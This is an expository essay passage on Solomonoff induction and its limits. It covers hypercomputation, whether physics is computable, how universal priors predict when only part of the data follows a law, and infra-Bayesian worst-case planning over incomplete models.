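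Etesi and Németi, in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, distinguish what an algorithm can compute, what an idealised device could compute under a chosen physical theory, and what a device could compute given everything we know about our universe. They argue that under classical general relativity, an idealised device could compute things that no algorithm can. They don't claim this about our universe, where even most ordinary computable functions might take too long to compute. Their thought experiment, described in *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation* (2009), uses a slowly rotating black hole. The computer stays outside while the observer falls in towards the inner horizon, a second boundary inside the black hole.

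If our universe allowed a black-hole computer, taking the reference machine from physics would change the prior by more than a constant factor. The invariance theorem requires each machine to have an interpreter for the other, and no ordinary program can simulate the black-hole computer. For example, Ω would have a short program on the black-hole computer.

The observer could also calculate M. The computer outside would approximate M(x) from below and send a flash each time the total passed another thousandth. The observer would count the flashes, at most a thousand, and learn M(x) to within a thousandth. But Putnam's diagonal argument would then apply to M, because an observer who could repeat the procedure for every new bit, with enough precision, could build a sequence that M never learns. Predicting everything in such a world would require a prior that its inhabitants could not compute.

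There are several physical objections:

- Light emitted outside over an endless time would reach the observer in a finite time, so its frequency and energy would rise without limit. It might destroy the observer or the inner horizon. Etesi and Németi argue that a better design can avoid the obstacles raised in earlier work, including the observer's destruction.
- According to the strong cosmic censorship conjecture, in any physically reasonable spacetime the state of the world at one moment determines its whole past and future. Malament-Hogarth spacetimes lack this property. *A proof of the Geroch-Horowitz-Penrose formulation of the strong cosmic censor conjecture* (2012) adds that every spacetime without it is Malament-Hogarth in a generalised sense.
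- The computer needs energy forever and an unlimited memory. With a fixed memory, it would eventually repeat an earlier state, so a long but finite computation would give the same answer. Black holes also evaporate, in about 10^67 years for one with the mass of the Sun, and accelerating expansion limits how much computing any observer can still do.
- Most models of quantum gravity assume that time is granular, according to *Some Thoughts on Hypercomputation*, which also cites experimental evidence against this. If time is granular, all signals sent after a certain date would arrive within the last grain before the event. An observer who couldn't separate them would learn only the result of a very long finite search.

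These objections make a black-hole oracle very unlikely in our universe. But they rely on more than classical general relativity, so the computability of physics is an assumption that needs its own support.

### Does finite entropy make a source computable?

Özkural claims to have that support. Solomonoff's error bound applies if K(μ) is finite. The Bekenstein bound implies that any system of finite size and energy has finite entropy, and Özkural takes this to mean that a program can compute its probabilities. He adds that a finite quantum system has a finite number of parameters and that a universal quantum computer can simulate any local quantum system. He concludes that Solomonoff's theorem applies to every physical source, and that this "has been physically proven".

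If a coin lands heads with probability Ω, each toss has an entropy of at most one bit, but no program can compute the coin's probabilities. The same is true of a single qubit if measuring it gives 1 with probability Ω. Entropy is the average number of bits needed to record a result when we already know the probabilities. K(μ) is the number of bits needed to specify those probabilities, so it is infinite here even though the entropy is small.

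The argument from quantum computers has a similar gap. In discussing whether a computer could simulate a brain, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) points out that such a simulation needs the system's initial state and its Hamiltonian, the operator that determines how the system changes. If either contains an uncomputable number, no program can supply it exactly. The survey *Hypercomputation* quotes an earlier, more limited thesis by the logician Georg Kreisel that covers only discrete systems.

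Özkural's argument therefore depends on finite precision, which is enough for the coin. If we round the probability of heads to 40 binary digits, it changes by less than one part in a trillion, and detecting that difference would take about 10^24 tosses. M also doesn't need to be given the probability in advance. A short program can mix all possible biases so that it assigns any series of n tosses at least 1/(2√n) of the probability that the best fixed bias gives it. M dominates this mixture, so the expected total of its squared errors is at most ½ ln(2√n), plus a constant. Without the constant, that is 3.8 after a million tosses and 7.3 after a trillion. The average squared error per toss therefore shrinks towards zero, even though the total may keep growing.

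*Algorithmic Idealism* therefore assumes less than Özkural does. It requires only that Solomonoff induction succeed in our world, and the world doesn't have to be discrete or deterministic for that to happen.

Rounding fails when a system amplifies small differences. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles at every step, with any whole part removed, and we record before each doubling whether it is at least one half. The record lists the binary digits of the starting value. If that value is Ω, knowing its first 40 binary digits lets us predict the first 40 entries correctly but doesn't help us predict later ones.

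Özkural would reply that no physical quantity has endless digits, because measurements below the Planck scale are impossible. A position within one metre, given to the nearest Planck length, has about 116 binary digits. After 116 doublings, any further digits would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from quantum events with computable probabilities. This would save the argument, but it relies on unsettled physics. The uncertainty principle limits how precisely position and momentum can be defined together, but doesn't limit either one alone. A smallest length is still a hypothesis, and a limit on measurement wouldn't by itself show that finer digits have no effect.

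The argument works best for an isolated system with finitely many distinguishable states and a fixed deterministic rule, because a program can then contain the rule as a finite table. Useful prediction also requires the rule to be simple, because the table could be too large to learn row by row. One kilogram of matter within a radius of 10 centimetres can hold up to 2.6 × 10^42 bits, so its table could have 2^(2.6 × 10^42) rows. If the entries followed no pattern, the source would still be computable and the error bound finite, but nobody could collect enough data to learn the table.

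### Do undecidable questions make the universe uncomputable?

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Özkural's, using logic instead of entropy. They treat a theory of quantum gravity as a finite set of axioms with mechanical rules for drawing conclusions, so Gödel's incompleteness theorem applies. Wolchover (2026) explains in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that there will always be true mathematical statements that don't follow from the axioms. Faizal and colleagues also use Tarski's theorem that such a system can't define truth for its own statements, and Chaitin's work on the limits of proof.

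They conclude that no purely algorithmic theory of everything can be complete. Their "Meta-Theory of Everything" therefore adds a truth predicate, T, which certifies true statements that no algorithm can derive. They also conclude that our universe is "definitely not a simulation", because any simulation would be algorithmic.

Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, objects that a limit on what we can prove about a system doesn't limit what the system can do. In the Game of Life, no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever stabilise, but a laptop can always compute the next step. The universe would be impossible to simulate only if getting from one state to the next required answering an undecidable question, and Redden finds no evidence of such a process.

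This objection seems decisive for universal priors. A world program has to compute a history, and M gives the program weight without anyone proving theorems about it. The physical examples in the 2025 paper don't change this. For instance, no algorithm can decide for every idealised infinite material whether exciting it takes some minimum energy, but a program can simulate any finite sample whose parameters are computable.

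The paper also misstates Chaitin's theorem, which concerns statements that a particular string's complexity exceeds some limit. The paper claims that every sufficiently complex statement is undecidable. But if N is a number with a million random digits, "N = N" is very complex and trivial to prove.

A sympathetic letter by Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, asked whether the theory gives human minds a special role. Faizal and colleagues reply that it does not, and that nature contains truths beyond any algorithm, just as it contains solutions to Einstein's equations. They argue that the alternative is an inconsistent reality. But this leaves out Redden's possibility of a consistent world that a program can run, even though every theory about that world leaves some truths unproved. If a Game of Life pattern never dies out,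 that is still true when a laptop runs it, and the program needs no truth predicate to make it true.

Another critique, *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (2026), objects that "non-algorithmic understanding" fills a gap in physics with an undefined idea. That is a little unfair, since the 2025 paper lists formal conditions for T. However, it doesn't identify a physical process whose behaviour depends on T.

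Such a process might also have to be far more powerful than a halting oracle. If T covers every true statement of arithmetic, as the appeal to Tarski suggests, even Schmidhuber's general machines couldn't print the list of statements it certifies, and M_G would have no finite program for that list.

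## How do universal priors predict when the physical model has gaps?

A process that no program can compute would leave a gap in every world program, but gaps in physical models usually have more ordinary causes. Readings may be missing because a cloud hid a star for a minute. The starting state may be unknown, as when an astronomer knows the laws of motion but not where a comet started. Or a theory may cover only part of the data, predicting the dates of eclipses but not solar flares. M handles missing readings and unknown starting states by summing over more programs. A partial theory is harder to include because every hypothesis in M has to give probabilities for all the data.

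### Missing readings

If a bit is missing, we sum M over both of its possible values. The earlier toy machine has three programs: 10 prints 010101… forever, 110 prints 010 and then nothing more, and 111 copies whatever bits follow it. Suppose the data are 0?0, with the second bit lost.

| Completed data | Weight so far | Weight if the next bit is 0 | Weight if the next bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
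| 010 | 25/64 | 1/128 | 33/128 |
| 000 | 1/64 | 1/128 | 1/128 |
| Total | 26/64 | 2/128 | 34/128 |

The missing bit was a 1 with probability 25/26, or about 96%. The next bit will be a 1 with probability 34/52, about 65%, compared with 66% when nothing is missing.

Dominance still holds when data are missing, because it holds for each way of filling the gap and therefore for the sum of their probabilities. A gap of k bits requires summing 2^k terms, which takes more computation but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

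The sum assumes that whether a reading is missing doesn't depend on its value. This assumption fails if, for example, bright flares overload a detector, because a missing reading is then evidence of a flare. We can allow for this by giving "no reading" its own code, so that programs have to predict the gaps as well as the readings.

### An unknown starting state

Suppose a star flashes once every eight seconds. A program can contain this rule and read three bits from its input to choose the time of the first flash, so each of the eight possible times gets one eighth of the rule's weight. After three seconds without a flash, five times remain, and the chance of a flash in the next second is one in five. If the star then flashes, only one time remains. Specifying the starting state takes three bits beyond those needed for the rule, however long the observations continue.

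If a law takes l bits and the data reveal k bits of the starting state, M gives the data a probability of at least about 2^(−(l + k)). The squared errors then total at most about 0.35 · (l + k). For a law of 1,000 bits and a starting state of 300 bits, this bound is 451 if the data eventually reveal the whole state, and 360 if they reveal only 40 bits of it. The other 260 bits don't raise the bound, because programs that differ only in those bits print the same data and their weights add up. Someone who knew the law but not the state would also have to learn the 40 bits, so M's only disadvantage against that person is having to learn the 1,000 bits of the law.

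For a system that amplifies small differences, k keeps growing. If the new digits have no computable probabilities, the law predicts only part of the data.

### When every second bit is a copy

In the simplest partial law, each even-numbered bit of a sequence copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Two boxes would produce such a sequence if each printed the binary digits of Ω, the halting probability, and they took turns after every bit. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) remarks that every child would soon learn to predict the copies, but lists whether the universal prior M would as an open question.

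If the odd bits were fair coin flips, a short program could generate the sequence by flipping a coin and printing each result twice. By Solomonoff's convergence theorem, M's predictions of the even bits would then converge to the correct values with probability one. The theorem doesn't apply if the odd bits have no computable probabilities, because then the whole sequence has none either.

A guarantee that holds "with probability one" also allows exceptions. Milovanov (2020), in *Predictions and algorithmic statistics for infinite sequences*, explains that some universal priors predict badly on some sequences that pass every computable test of randomness. He proposes predicting with whichever computable distribution best explains the data, which keeps the total squared error finite on each of these sequences. Since Ω passes the tests, his method would learn the copies from the two boxes.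 It has no such guarantee if the odd bits are not random for any computable distribution.

### Competing with every computable predictor

The case for using M doesn't depend on where the data come from. Even if the universe is uncomputable, people's prediction methods are probably computable, and M predicts almost as well as any computable method.

The theorem behind this, as Sterkenburg presents it, uses log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability given to the bit that occurs. Giving that bit a probability of one half loses one bit, and giving it a probability of one loses nothing. By dominance, a Bayesian mixture's total log loss on any sequence is at most −log₂ w bits higher than that of any predictor in the mixture, where w is that predictor's starting weight. For M and a predictor with a 100-bit program, the difference is at most about 100 bits.

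M's guarantee covers some uses of uncomputable data. If a person can use uncomputable digits from a box to predict something else, a program can read the same digits in the data and make the same predictions, so M can match the person. But M may still do badly if every computable predictor does badly.

The guarantee also bounds only M's total loss over all bits, so it doesn't ensure that M predicts the copies well. Suppose a 100-bit predictor gives each odd bit a probability of one half and is certain of each copy. Over a million pairs it loses a million bits, so M loses at most about 1,000,100. If M also loses one bit on every odd bit, it can lose only about 100 bits on the copies. But if M happens to predict the odd bits better and loses only 900,000 bits there, it can lose about 100,100 on the copies. M could then give one copy in ten a probability of only one half.

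We can't rule this out by comparing M with a predictor that uses M's own forecasts for the odd bits and is certain of the copies, because that predictor isn't computable, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Sterkenburg notes a related limit. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a mixture converges to the right answers on a sequence whenever some predictor in it does.

### Why normalising matters

Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, settled the question about the copies. The answer depends on whether we apply Solomonoff's correction for the probability that M loses to programs that stop printing. The corrected, or normalised, prior is M_norm. After the data x, it gives the next bit b the probability

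M(xb) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

They consider any computable rule that, after each history, either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is right every time it predicts, and it predicts infinitely often, then M_norm's probability for the predicted bits approaches one. The remaining bits can be anything at all. The proof compares the programs that print the right bit next with those that print the wrong one:

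1. Take all the programs that print the data so far and then contradict the rule. Because the rule always reaches a decision, a computer can watch each program's output and halt the program at its first contradiction.
2. Each of these programs now prints a single finite string and stops. Let m(x) be the probability that a universal machine prints exactly x and stops, which is about 2^(−K(x)). The combined weight of the contradicting programs is at most a constant times m of the data with the wrong bit added.
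3. Changing that last bit to the right one alters the complexity by at most a constant, so m is about the same for both strings.
4. Along any infinite sequence, m(x)/M(x) tends to zero, by a theorem of Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky. Roughly, a program that stops has to specify where its output ends, and one that keeps printing doesn't.
5. The weight behind the wrong bit therefore becomes negligible compared with the weight behind the right one.

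This argument controls the odds between a 0 and a 1, which are all that M_norm uses, but not the share of programs that print neither.

On the toy machine, that share is 0.32 after the data 010 and vanishes as soon as another bit arrives. On a universal machine, it can keep coming back. To show this, Lattimore and colleagues start with an empty string z and approximate M from below. Whenever the estimate for z followed by some bit passes 2^(−n), they add the opposite bit to z. Each addition lowers M(z) by at least 2^(−n), so the process must end, and when it does, the two possible next bits have a combined weight of at most 2^(1−n). But a program that prints z and then outputs nothing more needs little more information than the number n, so M(z) is at least about 2^(−K(n)). For n = 40, the probability that the data continue is therefore about three in a billion, ignoring constants.

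Joining longer and longer strings of this kind produces an infinite sequence on which M repeatedly assigns a probability close to one that the data have ended. Lattimore and colleagues then write every bit of this sequence twice. The programs that stop just before a copy have enough weight to keep M's probability for the copies from converging to one.

M's failure here is limited. Its probability for the copies stays above some positive constant, and, like M_norm, it eventually gives every right copy a higher probability than the wrong one. Either can be used to predict which bit is likelier, but normalising is better for anyone who needs probabilities and is willing to assume that the data will continue.

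Normalising has few drawbacks. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) points out that M_norm is never smaller than M, so it keeps dominance and Solomonoff's bound. Its forecasts are also no harder to approximate than M's. However, a computer can approximate M from below, and can approximate M_norm only with estimates that may rise and fall. Sterkenburg therefore asks why, once we give up approximation from below, we shouldn't mix all the distributions that a computer can approximate in the weaker sense.

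### What the theorem leaves open

One application is learning to label examples. Suppose the data alternate between images of handwritten characters and the codes for those characters. M_norm learns a computable rule that links each image to its code, even if no computable process determines which characters people write.

The rule must reach a decision, even if only to abstain, after every history that actually occurs. For example, if the data consist of programs, each followed by the first bit it prints, a rule can run each program to find that bit, so M_norm learns to predict those bits. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that may run forever instead of abstaining.

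They also left open what happens if the partial law gives only probabilities, for example if each copy is right 90% of the time. The theorem gives no rate of convergence. They suggested that the total error on the predicted bits might be at most proportional to the complexity of the rule, but didn't prove it.

Methods that treat abstaining as normal do have a rate. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) considers a finite list of "specialists" that may each abstain at some steps. The forecast is a weighted average of the predictions from specialists that don't abstain, and only those specialists' weights change when the next bit arrives.

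Suppose a copying specialist starts with a weight of 0.01 and predicts only the copies, while a coin-flip specialist has the other 0.99 and predicts every bit. The forecast for the first copy is 0.505. Each correct copy doubles the odds on the copying specialist, so after 20 copies they are over 10,000 to one. Only the coin-flip specialist predicts the odd bits, and its weight doesn't change on them. Under log loss, the total loss on the copies cannot exceed log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, whatever the odd bits are. If the copying specialist started with a weight of 2^(−100), the limit would be 100 bits. The theorem covers only finite lists of specialists, so it doesn't provide a universal prior.

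### Incomplete models

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, treats partial laws as hypotheses. An incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning any mixture of two members is also a member. The copying model is the set of all distributions under which every even bit matches the bit before it. This set allows every possible distribution over the odd bits, without weighting any above the others.

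Kosoy proves that for any countable list of incomplete models, some forecaster's predictions converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that the true source satisfies. Several incomplete models can be true at once, whereas at most one complete hypothesis can be the true distribution. For example, if the source satisfies one model that requires the copies and another that requires every tenth odd bit to be 0, the predictions come to satisfy both.

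The proof treats a forecast as the prices in a betting market. If the forecaster gives the next copy a probability of 0.7, a gambler who follows the copying model pays 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the copy is right, and then makes 30 cents when it is. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that the forecaster can always choose prices at which the gamblers as a group make no net profit, which limits each gambler's winnings. If this gambler can never win more than $50, the forecaster can give a copy a probability of 0.9 or lower at most 500 times.

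This approach covers the probabilistic laws that Lattimore and colleagues left open for M_norm, as well as models that restrict an observation without predicting it. One of Kosoy's examples requires each of three possible readings to have probability at least 0.1, which fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time. The unconstrained observations may even depend on the forecasts.

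Kosoy's theorem has no error bound like Solomonoff's, which limits the total prediction error when the true hypothesis is, say, 1,000 bits long. It also proves that a forecaster exists without addressing how much computation the forecaster would need.

### A region where physics is silent

Suppose physicists know the laws everywhere except inside a small region, and a detector outside it takes a reading every second. The known laws give probabilities, based on earlier readings, for every reading except those that depend on what has just come out of the region. Kosoy's paper includes models of this form, which give probabilities at some times and not at others. If the model is on the forecaster's list, the forecasts for the covered readings converge to the probabilities given by the laws, whatever the region emits.

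The earlier readings must capture everything that comes out of the region and affects the later ones. If the region sends out a pulse that no instrument records, the model must also leave open any reading that the pulse might affect. After an hour, that could be any reading within one light hour of the region. Detectors all around the region's boundary would solve this problem.

M has no silent hypotheses, so each of its programs must fill the gap with something. In an interview with Filan, Kosoy warned that a Bayesian who does this may fail to learn even the regular part of the data. For example, suppose every copy is right, 90% of the odd bits are ones, and someone considers only these two models:

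| | Odd bits | Copies | Log loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Fair coin flips | Always right | 1 bit |
| Model B | 90% ones | Right 70% of the time | 0.98 bits |

After 10,000 pairs, the odds favour B by about 2^164 to one. The Bayesian then expects 30% of copies to be wrong, although no copy has ever been wrong.

This happens only because the two models fill the gap differently. If both treated the odd bits as coin flips, those bits would favour neither model, and A would win. M avoids this mistake because it also contains a program with 90% ones and perfect copies. The mistake is still possible when no program describes the odd bits well. In that case, M_norm's theorem covers deterministic laws but not laws that give only probabilities, such as those of quantum mechanics.

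### Preparing for the worst case

A forecaster can learn an incomplete model without being pessimistic about what it leaves open. Pessimism enters when an agent chooses an action, because a set of distributions gives each action a range of expected values instead of a single one. In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa judge an action by the worst value in its range, as infra-Bayesian physicalism does, and imagine that an adversary called Murphy picks the distribution. If the true distribution is in the set, the action's expected value is at least this worst value. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) notes that this worst-case rule also follows from natural axioms about preferences.

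Suppose a space probe can fly around the silent region and return 60 images, or fly through it and return 100 images if it survives and none if it doesn't. The model allows any chance of survival, so the worst case for flying through is zero images, and a planner who goes by the worst case sends the probe around. Someone who completes the model by guessing a 70% chance of survival expects 70 images and sends the probe through. The next table shows how many fewer images per probe each choice returns, on average, than the better of the two.

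| True chance of survival | Cost of flying around | Cost of flying through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 40 | 0 |
| 90% | 30 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0 | 50 |
| 0% | 0 | 60 |

Pessimism loses many images if the region is safe, as does acting on the guess if the region is dangerous. Partial knowledge reduces the loss from pessimism. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) represents such knowledge as an interval of probabilities. If the chance of survival is known to lie between 65% and 95%, the worst case for flying through is 65 images, so the pessimist also sends the probe through.

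Averaging over the set would avoid the pessimism, but Kosoy told Filan that it leads back to an ordinary Bayesian prior, with guarantees only for environments that match that prior. Such a prior can fail badly if the unknown part of the world responds to the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a predictor, Omega, that offers Bob a bet on one of two yes-or-no questions. Bob wins $1.10 if he answers correctly and loses $1 if he doesn't. He has an even chance on each question and assumes that Omega's choice is unrelated to his answers, so he expects to gain 5 cents. But he gets both right only a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can pick one he gets wrong, so his true average is a loss of 47.5 cents. An agent that allows for every way Omega might choose would decline the bet.

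### Worst cases over time

A worst-case agent must also be careful about how it learns from evidence. Diffractor and Vanessa describe an agent that sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". In one environment, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the other, it gets 0.5 for either answer if the coin lands tails, but if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

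Before the toss, the best policy is to always say "tails", which guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for naming the side that came up. Once the coin lands heads, the two answers look equally good because each earns 1 in one environment and 0 in the other. To stick to the better policy, the agent has to remember how much the tails outcome contributes to its expected reward, which is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) therefore gives each member of the set an offset term as well as probabilities.

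A pessimist who always flies around the region never finds out whether it is safe. To learn, the pessimist must also have narrower models on the list, such as one in which at least 80% of probes survive, and be willing to test them. These models can still be very incomplete. Some of those in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) contain only a recommended action and a lower limit on its value, and leave every other action open. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* describes a framework that compares a learner with someone who knows the true set of permitted outcomes from the start, but not which of them an adversary will choose. A learner that succeeds by this standard finds out which set is right but stays pessimistic about what happens within it.

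### When silence decides the choice

The worst-case rule can also become useless if the model places no limits on what happens in the region. For example, if the model allows the region to emit a burst of radiation that destroys the Earth tomorrow, every action has the same worst case, so the rule gives no reason to prefer one over another. For the rule to be useful, the model has to limit what can leave the region, perhaps by requiring energy to be conserved at its boundary.

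The silent region could also be everything beyond the cosmological horizon. An incomplete model can cover all the astronomer's readings without specifying whether anything exists there. The forecasts are the same as before, and nobody has to accept million-to-one odds that depend on the choice of universal machine.

This lack of a prediction still affects choices, though. The planners of the colony ship would have to allow for the possibility that it disappears at the horizon. In that worst case there are no settlers, so they would spend the money on saving lives on Earth instead. If they were considering a launch that would kill any people beyond the horizon, the worst case would be that those people exist. Planning for the worst case therefore gives full weight to harms that nobody can observe and none to benefits that nobody can observe.
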